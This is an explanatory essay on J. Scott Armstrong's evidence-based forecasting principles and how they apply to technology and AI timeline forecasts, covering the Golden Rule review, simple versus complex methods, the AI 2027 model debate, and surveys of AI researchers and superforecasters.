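# J. Scott Armstrong's forecasting principles applied to technology and AI forecasting

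## Armstrong's principles and the evidence behind them

J. Scott Armstrong (1937–2023) was an American professor of marketing who spent more than fifty years studying which methods produce accurate forecasts. He trained as an engineer, earned a doctorate in management at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and taught at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania from 1968 until 2020, according to Penn Almanac's *J. Scott Armstrong, Marketing*. He also helped found the *Journal of Forecasting*, the *International Journal of Forecasting* and the learned society behind them, the International Institute of Forecasters (*In memory of Professor J. Scott Armstrong*). Stuart Armstrong, who has written about predictions of AI, is a different person.

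Armstrong held that forecasters should choose a method for its record in comparative tests. Researchers forecast the same quantities by two or more methods, using only what they could have known at the time, and compare the errors. These tests are out-of-sample, because the outcomes play no part in building the method. A close fit to past data is a poor substitute. *Forecasting Methods and Principles* (Armstrong and Green, 2017) recalls a 1970 exercise in which Armstrong took 31 observations of 30 variables from a book of random numbers and applied stepwise regression, a common statistical procedure. The resulting model had eight variables and seemed to explain 85 per cent of the variation.

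A test also needs a benchmark. Armstrong often used the no-change forecast, which is simply that a quantity will stay at its present level. With Fred Collopy he developed a measure for the comparison, the relative absolute error:

RAE = |forecast − outcome| ÷ |no-change forecast − outcome|

Suppose sales are 100, a model forecasts 130, and sales turn out to be 110. The model misses by 20 and the no-change forecast by 10, so the RAE is 2, and the firm would have forecast more accurately by assuming no change. An RAE below 1 means the method beat the benchmark.

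### From 139 principles to two rules

Armstrong's textbook *Long-Range Forecasting* (1978) summarized the research to that point. A larger collective effort began in 1997 and led to the handbook *Principles of Forecasting* (2001). Forty experts each reviewed the evidence in their own area for it, with help from 123 outside reviewers. Armstrong and Pagell (2003), in *Reaping Benefits from Management Research*, define a principle as a statement of a condition and an action. Their example is that when uncertainty is high, one should combine forecasts from two or more methods. The handbook's summary chapter lists 139 principles. The contributors, who decided for themselves what counted as evidence, identified 545 publications with direct evidence, or about four per principle, though some principles had many studies and others none.

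In 2015, Armstrong and his co-authors condensed the 139 principles into two rules, conservatism and simplicity. *Golden rule of forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2015) presents the first rule and defines a conservative forecast as one consistent with cumulative knowledge about the situation and about forecasting methods. Armstrong, Green and Graefe had started from a narrower idea, that forecasters should predict less change when they are uncertain, but dropped it because existing knowledge sometimes points to a large change. The second rule is that decision-makers should easily understand the method, the knowledge behind it, the relationships in any model, and how the forecast bears on the decision.

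A checklist of 28 guidelines spells out the Golden Rule, and several of them concern judgement. Forecasters should avoid unaided judgement, meaning opinions about the future formed without a structured procedure. One alternative is structured analogies, in which five to twenty experts independently list similar past cases, rate how similar each is to the present one and report how it turned out. An administrator then takes the case each expert rated most similar, and the most common outcome among these cases becomes the forecast. Another alternative is judgemental bootstrapping, in which a statistician models how an expert makes forecasts and then uses the model in place of the expert, because it applies the expert's rules more consistently.

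For extrapolation, forecasters should use the longest relevant series of data and often damp the trend, which means shrinking it, usually more strongly the further ahead they look. They should also consider causal forces, which push a quantity up, down or back towards a norm regardless of its past trend. If these forces oppose the trend, forecasters should damp it heavily or ignore it. If two forces push a quantity in opposite directions, it helps to split the quantity into parts and project each separately. For example, road deaths equal miles driven, which tend to rise, multiplied by deaths per mile, which tend to fall.

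Forecasters who build causal models should use prior knowledge to select variables and include all the important ones. They should also disclose their data and methods, test rival hypotheses, and avoid adjusting a model's output by intuition.

Another principle is combining, which means averaging forecasts from different people, data or methods, usually with equal weights. If two forecasts are 80 and 130 and the outcome is 100, their errors are 20 and 30, or 25 on average, while the combined forecast of 105 misses by only 5. When both forecasts fall on the same side of the outcome, the combined forecast's error equals their average error. The combined error is therefore never larger than the average error of the components, and combining helps most when they err in different directions.

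### How the Golden Rule review measured its evidence

Armstrong and colleagues deduced the guidelines from their definition of conservatism, then searched for relevant experiments. They compared the errors of forecasts that followed a guideline with those of forecasts from a less conservative approach. When a paper contained several comparisons, they averaged them so that each paper counted once. They found 105 papers and counted 102 as supporting the guidelines, including those in which the conservative method was about as accurate as the alternative. Four more papers on judgemental adjustment bring the total to 109, of which 70 give the size of the effect.

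On average, following a guideline cut error by 31 per cent. If ignoring a guideline gives an error of 100, following it gives 69, so ignoring it raises error by 100 ÷ 69 − 1, or about 45 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues report 44 per cent because the reduction before rounding is nearer 30.6 per cent.

The evidence varies greatly from one guideline to the next. These are the figures for some that matter to long-range forecasts:

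| Guideline | Papers with evidence | Papers giving size of effect | Average error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decompose the problem | 17 | 9 | 35% |
| Avoid unaided judgement | 2 | 1 | 45% |
| Use structured analogies | 3 | 3 | 57% |
| Combine independent judges' forecasts | 18 | 10 | 15% |
| Decompose by causal forces | 1 | 1 | 64% |
| Modify trends in variable or unstable series | 8 | 8 | 12% |
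| Modify trends that conflict with causal forces | 1 | 1 | 31% |
| Modify trends when the horizon is longer than the data | 1 | 1 | 43% |
| Combine forecasts from diverse methods | 15 | 14 | 15% |
| Avoid unstructured adjustments | 4 | 1 | 64% |

Seven of the 28 guidelines have no evidence and follow only from the logic of the rule. Another seven have one paper each. The average of 31 per cent gives the same weight to each of the twenty guidelines with a measured effect, regardless of how many papers support it, and this makes the result look better than it should. The ten guidelines whose effect comes from a single paper average about 35 per cent, while the ten with two or more papers average about 26 per cent. When Armstrong and colleagues weight by papers instead, ignoring conservative procedures increases error by about a third, well below the 44 per cent they get with equal weights.

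A later revision shows how much one study can move the average. The 64 per cent figure for avoiding unstructured adjustments came from one experiment with 48 subjects. In 2017 Armstrong and Green replaced that guideline with an unqualified instruction to avoid adjusting forecasts, for which they listed no comparison. The average reduction in error fell from 31 to 28 per cent, and the corresponding increase in error from 44 to 39 per cent, almost entirely because that experiment was no longer included.

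Armstrong, Green and Graefe compiled the evidence for their own rule, and some of it is their own work. Six guidelines have a measured effect that depends on the only paper found, and five of these draw on research by Armstrong or Graefe. The three did ask lead authors whose papers they relied on to check the summaries and suggest missing studies, and 84 per cent of those they could reach replied. Even so, with 102 of 105 papers in favour, readers should wonder whether the search missed some studies. An early draft, *Golden Rule of Forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2014), counted 150 comparisons and none against. The published version had three papers against, and a commentary by the forecasting researchers Robert Fildes and Fotios Petropoulos suggested a fourth.

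None of this overturns the direction of the findings, and combining and damping have many independent studies behind them. It is less clear whether the findings apply to technology forecasting, because most of the tests concern product sales, elections, economic series and the outcomes of disputes, over horizons that mostly run from a month to ten years. A forecaster of advanced AI perhaps most needs the guideline on horizons longer than the available data. Its single test used thirteen weeks of sales data to forecast the first year's sales of new medicines, and it tested averaging the growth of similar products. Everette Gardner, the leading researcher on damping, expressed reservations about this guideline. In their reply to critics, *Golden rule of forecasting rearticulated*, Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2015) granted that it had only one comparative study. They defended it with a reasonable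 argument rather than more test results, saying that nobody should put much confidence in a dramatic fifty-year forecast drawn from five years of data.

### Goodwin's objections

Paul Goodwin, another forecasting researcher, accepted several of the principles but argued in *Is a more liberal approach to conservatism needed in forecasting?* (2015) that the word "conservative" and the idea of a single golden rule could mislead. Goodwin also wanted more work on how far the principles apply to probability forecasts and to interval forecasts, which give a range with a stated chance of containing the outcome.

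Green and colleagues largely defended their use of the word "conservative". They replied that Goodwin had offered no alternative and that they meant adherence to cumulative knowledge, a sense they considered consistent with some ordinary uses. Goodwin's position seems stronger, because most people who hear that a forecast is conservative will take it to predict little change, a meaning Green and colleagues had considered and rejected.

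They agreed that more research on probabilities and intervals was desirable. Their 2014 draft had already set uncertainty aside and limited its claims to point forecasts, or single best estimates. This limit matters for AI timelines, which forecast when AI will reach a stated level of ability, often as probability distributions. Two forecasters might both give advanced AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2040, while one gives it a 5 per cent chance of arriving before 2030 and the other 25 per cent. Their point forecasts are identical, but a government deciding how fast to prepare would treat the two forecasts very differently. Knowing that a method reduces the average error of point forecasts would not help the government decide which forecaster to believe.

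Armstrong and Green published a separate checklist for uncertainty in 2017. They warned that both people and models tend to give ranges that are too narrow. In one study of 22 economists over eleven years, the outcome fell outside the economists' 95 per cent ranges about 43 per cent of the time, when it should have done so 5 per cent of the time. Armstrong and Green prefer to make forecasts as one would have made them in the past, measure the errors, and use those errors to set the width of the range. For a new situation, they advise using the errors of forecasts in analogous ones. Advanced AI has no earlier arrivals to test forecasts against, so the range depends on which analogies the forecaster chooses. If there are no suitable analogies, they recommend relying on the judgement of people who know the field, who should list the reasons why they might be wrong.

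### How the principles reached AI forecasting

Armstrong does not seem to have applied his principles to AI. The research interests on his website, *Dr. J. Scott Armstrong*, do not include it, and Green's *Dr Kesten C. Green—Curriculum Vitae*, dated November 2025, lists no publication or talk about it. Neither of them appears to have made a statement on when advanced AI might arrive. The closest they come is in the 2017 paper, where they list neural networks among the methods to avoid because they had found no good evidence of their accuracy. They were judging neural networks as forecasting tools, so the listing has no bearing on how capable AI might become.

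Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, pointed Vipul Naik to Armstrong's work. In 2014 Naik surveyed forecasting in many fields for the institute and got the impression that AI forecasting was insular and learned little from other domains. Its practitioners gave no clear reason for this. They usually argued that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer performance, had proved robust and that technology was fundamentally unlike the physical world.

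Naik advised AI forecasters to study the general forecasting literature, including the published list of principles, and explain which lessons apply to AI and which do not. They should begin with simple models, ask experts to look for weaknesses, and check whether specialists in a subject have any skill at forecasting it. They should also start collecting data early and record forecasts with their full reasoning, because "predicting" the past when the outcome is already known is a weak test. Much of this agrees with Armstrong, but Naik acknowledged knowing the 2001 handbook only through summaries and shorter works. Naik thus brought Armstrong's general outlook to AI forecasting without closely examining the studies behind it.

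Naik and Armstrong disagree about scenario analysis, the construction of several detailed stories about how the future might go. Naik thought it could serve the main purposes of AI forecasting better than forecasts do. Armstrong and Green list scenarios among the methods to avoid. They found no study in which scenarios improved accuracy, and they point out that adding detail makes a story seem more likely even though it can only make the story less likely. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since Naik valued scenarios as preparation for a wide range of outcomes, while Armstrong and Green judged them as forecasts.

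## Simple trends and complex models in technology forecasting

*Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015) proposes a practical test for Armstrong's rule of simplicity, which is to ask the people who will use a forecast to explain how it was made and how it would help them decide. If they can, the procedure is simple, regardless of how many variables the model has or how much work went into it. In the 1970s, Armstrong interviewed analysts at a large firm that had paid an outside vendor a high price for a model of how advertising affected market share. None of them could explain how the model worked, even though the vendor had given courses on it.

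Green and Armstrong found 32 papers that together made 97 comparisons of simple and complex methods. The simple method was more accurate or about as accurate in 81 of them. Across the 25 papers that gave figures, complex methods had 27 per cent more error on average than simple ones. The increase was similar for judgement, extrapolation, causal models and ways of combining forecasts. Green and Armstrong had looked particularly for cases where complexity helped, but the balance of evidence did not favour it in any of the papers.

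Green and Armstrong call these assessments crude, partly because the studies defined simplicity in different ways. They also did the ratings themselves instead of asking users, and some of the ratings are generous. For example, they count Rule-Based Forecasting, which Collopy and Armstrong described in 1992, as a simple method. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, recounts that Monica Adya later replicated that work and found that its developers had reported six rules incorrectly and applied four incorrectly. Correcting the mistakes made little difference to accuracy, but the method is hard to call simple if its own developers misapplied it.

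### Simple models with many variables

A model can have many variables and still be simple enough for anyone to follow. Andreas Graefe combined all 27 causal variables from nine established regression models of American presidential elections into one model with equal weights. He put the variables on a common scale, gave each a plus or minus sign according to the direction of its effect, and added them up. Green and Armstrong report that the combined model's error was 48 per cent below that of the typical original model and 29 per cent below that of the best one.

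Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Is there a Golden Rule?*, nevertheless saw a conflict between simplicity and the advice to use all important variables. Green and Armstrong's definition answers the objection about the number of variables, but not the harder question of how to choose them. Fildes and Petropoulos give the example of credit scoring, where lenders have many plausible predictors and would struggle to pick the useful ones without advanced statistics.

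Fildes and Petropoulos also ran two tests. In the first, on petrol prices, an equal-weights model with four variables generally did worse than ordinary regression, and roughly matched it only when both had just 24 months of data. In the second, on 998 monthly series, a damped trend was the most accurate method overall, which is consistent with Armstrong's preference for simple methods. But ARIMA, a more elaborate family of models that forecasts a series from its own past values and errors, came second in almost every group. On series where the ranking of methods stayed stable over time, ARIMA beat some simpler methods by about 35 per cent. Fildes and Petropoulos concluded that forecasters should study the particular series they want to forecast before choosing a method. This is sound advice when there is enough history to test the choice, but forecasters of a new technology often lack that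 history.

### The dispute over computer spending

Armstrong applied the argument to technology in a dispute over future US spending on information systems. Gurbaxani and Mendelson (1990), in *An Integrative Model of Information Systems Spending Growth*, combined two influences on spending. A new technology tends to spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again once most potential users have it. Computing also keeps getting cheaper, which leads people to buy more of it. If falling prices raise spending by a steady percentage each year, spending will keep growing exponentially even after the S-curve has flattened. Gurbaxani and Mendelson found this pattern in the US data and concluded that their model would forecast better than a straight-line trend.

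Collopy, Adya and Armstrong (1994), in *Principles for Examining Predictive Validity*, argued that the comparison had favoured the diffusion model. Gurbaxani and Mendelson had fitted their own model to 28 observations and the rival to only two, and had used older data for the rival. Collopy and colleagues reran the comparison. They tested the models on data not used to fit them, used well-accepted methods as the benchmark, and required an adequate number of forecasts. They confirmed that adjusting for price was important, but found that simple trend extrapolation was more accurate than the price-adjusted diffusion models.

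Gurbaxani and Mendelson replied in *Modeling vs. Forecasting* (1994) that their main aim was to explain spending through economic theory, so their model should not be judged by the standards of "black box" extrapolation. They also rejected the retest itself and held that their results refuted the case for a linear trend. Their point about aims is only partly convincing, because they had claimed in 1990 that their model would forecast better. But it has some force when conditions change. If computer prices stopped falling, a forecaster could estimate the effect on spending with the price-adjusted model but not with a trend line.

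The shape of the trend also matters more the further ahead one looks. Suppose spending is 100 and grows by 10 in the first year. After five years, a straight line gives 150 and steady 10 per cent growth gives 161; after twenty years, they give 300 and 673. A straight line could therefore be accurate in a test over a few years and still forecast the next twenty poorly.

### Trends and experts in past technology forecasts

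A collection of old forecasts offers a broader test than a single series. In 2012 Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group, an American consultancy, completed a large collection for the US Office of the Secretary of Defense. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, judged 2,092 specific enough to assess, and verified 1,055. Forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded more often than those made by other methods, and short-term forecasts did better than long-term ones.

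*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), a related paper by Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, including Mullins, separated whether an event happened from when it happened. The events that experts forecast happened most often, while quantitative methods were best at predicting timing. Forecasters were as likely to expect events too early as too late. Since an AI timeline is mainly a forecast of timing, the timing result favours trends. The experts' success is also harder to interpret, because a forecaster who names only safe events will see most of them happen.

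These studies are a limited guide to advanced AI. They leave out vague forecasts, and Mullins's team verified only about half of those it could assess. The team also could not predict a forecast's accuracy from the attributes it had recorded. Computing may also be unusually easy to forecast. Albright (2002) reviewed forecasts made in 1967 and found about 80 per cent of those on computers and communication correct, compared with less than about half in all other fields. Albright attributed this accuracy to steady trends in capability and cost that were already visible in 1967.

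Newer work on energy also favours trends over experts. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, made forecasts for six technologies as if from various past years and compared them with actual costs in 2019. Some of their models had costs falling with time, as in Moore's law. Others used Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

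cost = cost of the first unit × (cumulative production)^(−b)

With b = 0.32, for example, each doubling cuts the cost by about 20 per cent. The models' forecasts were closer to the 2019 costs than the experts' were, but both underestimated progress in almost every technology. A simple forecast need not predict little change, and damping the trends further would have made these forecasts worse.

Models based on time and models based on production give the same forecast when production grows at a steady rate. If production speeds up, only Wright's law, which is based on production, implies that costs will fall faster. *Forecasting technological innovation* (2012), which tested such models on past data, found production the better basis for forecasts.

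When a technology has little production history, experts can help forecasters estimate its rate of improvement. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which Sievert and colleagues asked experts to rate how complex a technology's design was and how much customization it needed, then used the ratings to choose a rate of cost reduction from the record of similar technologies. For solar and wind power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 per cent. Armstrong would probably have approved, since the method asked experts about what they knew and took the trend from historical data.

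For AI, it is hard to find a trend that measures the right thing. Muehlhauser, who in 2016 called Mullins's study the most exhaustive of its kind he had seen, still gave very little weight to the usual extrapolation, which projects when computers will match the processing power of the human brain. Estimates of that power differed by many orders of magnitude, and most AI scientists Muehlhauser had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck. A trend in operations per second does not capture improvements in algorithms, and he saw no clear way to extrapolate those.

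### The AI 2027 timeline model

By 2025 forecasters had a more direct measure, the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. It became one of the main inputs to the timeline model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published that year. The model forecasts when AI will become a "superhuman coder", better at programming than the best human engineers. In a detailed critique, the pseudonymous writer titotal argued that the model was too complicated and had very little empirical validation.

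Much of the dispute concerned whether the time horizon would grow faster than exponentially. In exponential growth every doubling takes the same time, while in "superexponential" growth each doubling takes less time than the one before. If every doubling takes six months, ten doublings take five years. If the first takes six months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the last, ten doublings take about three years and three months, and the horizon becomes infinite after five years. The forecast therefore depends heavily on an assumption that the existing data can barely test. The original model gave superexponential growth a 45 per cent chance, before counting any speed-up from AI doing AI research. In titotal's view, this kind of growth had no empirical backing and the particular curve was an arbitrary choice.

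Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. He agreed that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary but thought titotal's alternative was less plausible. He argued that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks would probably be much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. He also defended intuitive adjustments to estimated parameters and wanted the model to include every relevant factor, even where data were lacking. He considered the model the "least bad" timeline model available and thought publishing it let others see the reasoning and improve on it.

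The two conceded several mistakes, paid titotal a $500 bounty and dropped one argument for superexponential growth. An updated version of the model, which existed before the reply, had medians of 2029 and 2030 for the arrival of superhuman coders and still gave a chance of roughly 25 to 40 per cent that they would arrive by the end of 2027. Lifland first wrote that the critique would not move their overall median significantly, then amended this to say that it plausibly would. He added that someone who ruled out inherent superexponential growth but accepted the rest of the model would still get a chance above 10 per cent by the end of 2027.

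Armstrong died before *AI 2027* appeared, but his guidelines apply to both sides of the argument. The model does badly on Green and Armstrong's test of simplicity, because a user who misunderstands its labels cannot explain the forecast. Lifland acknowledged that one label had not been clear to readers: the case called "exponential" still became superexponential once AI began to automate research.

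Armstrong objected to adjusting a model's output, but he encouraged forecasters to use expert knowledge when setting up the model. Most of Lifland's parameter estimates are part of that setup, but one adjustment changed the output. To forecast when AI would reach the top score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Lifland and his colleagues fitted a curve to past scores and then changed the resulting date by judgement. The 2015 guideline, unlike its 2017 replacement, allowed adjustments made through a structured procedure, such as averaging independent written estimates.

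Armstrong would also have asked what the "least bad" model was being compared with. The obvious benchmark is a plain exponential extrapolation of the time horizon, and Lifland mentions a simpler model of this kind. A forecaster could publish both, record each model's predictions for the next year or two, and compare the errors. Until someone does this, titotal is right that the detail of the model should not raise anyone's confidence in its dates. But Lifland has a point about missing data, because a plain exponential trend assumes that AI will not speed up AI research, and that assumption also needs evidence.

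### What machine learning changes

The case for simplicity has weakened since 2015, as the M competitions show. These contests, started by the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis, compare many methods on the same large collection of time series. By Green and Armstrong's count, simple methods had 34 per cent less error than complex ones in the first competition (1982), 27 per cent less in the second (1993) and barely 1 per cent less in the third (2000). Green and Armstrong suggest that contestants had learned how hard simple methods were to beat and had begun to enter forecasts based on them.

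Neural networks did poorly throughout this period. In a later contest for such methods, the typical neural network was 4 per cent less accurate than a no-change forecast. As late as 2018, Makridakis and colleagues compared eight machine-learning methods with eight statistical ones, and the simpler statistical methods still performed better, according to The Global Treasurer's *"Simple" forecasting methods are still better* (2018).

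The fourth competition, M4, used 100,000 series, and entries that relied on machine learning alone again did badly. But the winner, Slawek Smyl of Uber, combined a neural network with exponential smoothing, a weighted average that gives more weight to recent observations. His hybrid beat the organizers' simple benchmark by nearly 10 per cent. In M5, held in 2020 on about 42,000 series of Walmart sales, most of the leading teams used machine learning. The winner beat the best simple benchmark by more than 20 per cent, but over 90 per cent of the teams failed to beat that benchmark.

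Green and Armstrong had said that advocates of complex methods should test them against good simple ones and publish the results whatever they were. The M5 competition did this, and the complex methods won. Few store managers could explain how the winning models reached their forecasts, so the result counts against a general rule of simplicity. It matters less for AI timelines, because the M5 teams could learn from thousands of related products whose sales followed similar patterns, while a forecaster of advanced AI has a few short series and no completed case. With so little data, a complex model can easily fit chance patterns in the past, as Armstrong showed with his random numbers.

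AI systems that forecast by reading the news and reasoning about a question are a bigger challenge to Armstrong's scepticism. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best AI systems on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. In spring 2025 the professionals led by 20 points per question. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (December 2026) reported that their lead had shrunk to 0.26 points on questions from May to August, which is a statistical tie. Armstrong and Green advised against using neural networks in 2017 because good evidence of their accuracy was lacking. That evidence now exists for short-term questions about world events.

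The people who build these systems nevertheless use some of Armstrong's favourite procedures. In the autumn 2025 tournament, 86 per cent of the winners who answered a survey combined several forecasts for each question, and winners who explicitly calculated base rates (how often similar events had happened before) tended to score higher than other winners. The builders have dropped the requirement that users understand the whole method, because nobody can yet fully explain how a large language model arrives at a probability. They rely instead on a record of tested forecasts, which Armstrong always valued more than a persuasive account of how a method worked. That record covers questions that resolve within months, so it offers little guidance on how far to trust an AI system's forecast of AI ten or twenty years ahead.

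## Expert opinion, analogies and combined forecasts of AI

For long-range forecasts, governments and journalists mostly rely on experts. J. Scott Armstrong thought this a poor way to foresee change. In *The Seer-Sucker Theory* (1980), he argued that expertise beyond a low minimum adds little to the accuracy of forecasts of change. The title refers to his claim that however much evidence there is against seers, "suckers will pay for the existence of seers". He advised hiring the cheapest expert, but accepted that a little knowledge improves forecasts and that experts are useful for judging the present situation.

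### The evidence for the seer-sucker theory

Most of the evidence came from finance. In 1933, for example, Alfred Cowles checked 90 stock market forecasts by a *Wall Street Journal* editor with a reputation for success and found that half were right. In psychology, Austin Grigg asked psychologists with doctorates, trainees and undergraduates to listen to short interviews with three clients and predict how each client would answer personality tests. The psychologists and the trainees both beat the undergraduates, but the psychologists did no better than the trainees.

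Armstrong attributed this to people's tendency to look for evidence that they are right. In an experiment by P. C. Wason, subjects saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to discover the rule behind them by proposing other sequences. The rule was simply that the numbers increase, but about three-quarters of the subjects missed it, usually because they tried only sequences that fitted their first guess. Armstrong expected people who consider themselves experts to be even worse at using contrary evidence. A later study of experts forecasting decisions in conflicts fits this view. According to INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, the experts' high-confidence forecasts were right 28 per cent of the time and their low-confidence forecasts 41 per cent.

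Armstrong also reported three studies in which experts did slightly better than others. In the one closest to technology forecasting, George Wise examined 1,556 predictions published in the United States between 1890 and 1940 and found a small advantage for people with experience in the relevant field. Armstrong admitted that the theory might not hold in every area. Share prices are a particularly hard test because they already reflect much of what experts know. The evidence therefore justifies asking experts to show that they can forecast, as Armstrong concluded, but does not establish that AI researchers cannot.

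### The 95 predictions

A study of AI predictions seemed to support the theory. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012) collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some from as early as the 1950s, and reduced each to a single date. The dates often differed by fifty years. About a third of them fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and the pattern looked much the same for the 62 predictions by supposed experts and the 33 by supposed non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the two groups were indistinguishable.

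Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, noticed that Armstrong and Sotala's data did not record who was an expert. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that they had apparently misread a column recording how each person reached their prediction. "Expert authority" in that column seems to have meant either an expert's unexplained intuition or a non-expert's reliance on experts. An expert who gave reasons therefore counted as a non-expert, and some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error.

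Stuart Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by occupation. Researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, put its arrival 10 to 25 years away in 54 per cent of their predictions, compared with 27 per cent for other AI researchers. The data were sparse and most of the predicted dates still lay in the future, so the regrouping could not show who was more accurate. The disagreement is still informative, because when forecasts lie fifty years apart, most must be badly wrong. Armstrong and Sotala also had good reason to expect poor performance, since experts tend to do well at repeated tasks with prompt feedback, and someone who forecasts the arrival of AGI may wait decades for feedback.

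### How wording moves the surveys

Grace and her colleagues have surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences three times. In 2016, 352 replied, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). By 2023 the number had grown to 2,778, as Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report. Each survey asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*. These are the years by which the combined forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance:

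| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every occupation. The date forecast for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet in 2023 it was 69 years later. Some of the gap may come from other differences between the questions. Only the task question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation question also came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon, which may have reminded people of obstacles.

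The forecasts also depended on the form of the answer. Respondents who had to name the year in which machines would have a 50 per cent chance of beating people at every task put it 17 years away, while the answers of those who had to give probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years.

Grace and colleagues followed one of the Golden Rule's guidelines by asking a question in more than one wording. They gave the two forms of answer equal weight, which is reasonable when nobody knows which is more accurate. Averaging the task and occupation dates would be harder to defend, because the answers contradict each other, which suggests that many respondents had no settled view. The 13-year fall in the task date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is small by comparison, since a change of wording moved the answer five times as far.

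The surveys even cast doubt on the one use Armstrong had recommended for experts, which was judging the present state of their field. Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the 2016 and 2022 answers with what AI had since done. The 2016 panel did well, with six milestones arriving earlier than it expected and six later. The 2022 panel expected AI to be able to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although a program had already beaten champions in 2019. Respondents may have assumed that a survey would not ask about something already achieved. But they also expected to wait between four and ten years for five things that ChatGPT could do three months after the survey closed. The present state of AI is apparently difficult to judge even for people in the field, many of whom work on one small part of it.

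Alexander suspects that respondents choose a number of years that sounds right, such as five for a problem of medium difficulty, whatever the current year. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical predicted date moved three years later, half as far as it would have if respondents had kept giving the same number of years.

### Forecasts about mathematics

Mathematics provides a partial check on these forecasts. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Sotala distinguished progress that needs only sustained work from progress that needs a new insight. Their example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

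Respondents to the 2023 survey forecast when an AI would be able to solve a long-standing problem of this kind "without more input from humans". Their combined forecast was a 50 per cent chance within 27 years, or by about 2050.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert on a later panel gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. This milestone is easier because people could do part of the work, so the earlier date does not by itself show that experts had become more optimistic.

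Another milestone in the surveys was an AI that routinely proves theorems worthy of top mathematics journals. Alexander gives the median date as 2066 in the 2016 survey and 2037 in the 2022 survey. The date for matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, moved from 2051 to 2027. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, an article by the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute, reports that AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The contests differ, but this result fits the 2022 date for the Putnam far better than the 2016 one.

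### The newest panel and the laboratories' leaders

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the panel that Murphy and colleagues describe, which includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of forecasting world events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results for April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. On the condition that this happened, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

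Readers can easily miss the phrase "if that happened". The experts' answers imply roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050 (half of 80 per cent), and the chance does not reach 50 per cent until some years later. Asking about the panel's future opinion can also mislead. An earlier round asked what percentage of panelists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid, and the institute reported the average answer, 23 per cent, as the chance of rapid progress. A critic objected to this in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025). Someone certain that progress would be moderate might still expect 23 per cent of the panel to call it rapid.

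The panel also forecast AI's time horizon on software tasks at an 80 per cent success rate. The median expert expected it to rise from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April to 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model, which was already most of the increase expected by the end of the year.

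Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts predicted much slower progress than leaders of AI companies, who warn of imminent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Predicting an early date can help a company attract investors and staff, and Armstrong advised choosing experts who are not involved in the situation. But company leaders can also see unreleased models that most outside experts cannot. Their incentives justify giving their dates little weight unless they publish their evidence, although they don't show that the dates are wrong.

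### Structured analogies

Armstrong's main alternative to asking experts for a date was structured analogies, a method that asks them about similar past cases. Each expert rates how similar the cases are to the new situation and matches their results to a list of its possible outcomes. The administrator then counts only the case each expert rated most similar. If those cases match outcome A for four experts, B for two and C for one, the forecast is A. Because experts do not choose the forecast directly, it is harder for them to start from the answer they want.

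In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) tested how well structured analogies helped experts forecast decisions in eight conflicts. Unaided experts were right 32 per cent of the time, little better than chance, while those using structured analogies were right 46 per cent of the time. Accuracy reached 60 per cent among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Letting experts collaborate did not improve accuracy.

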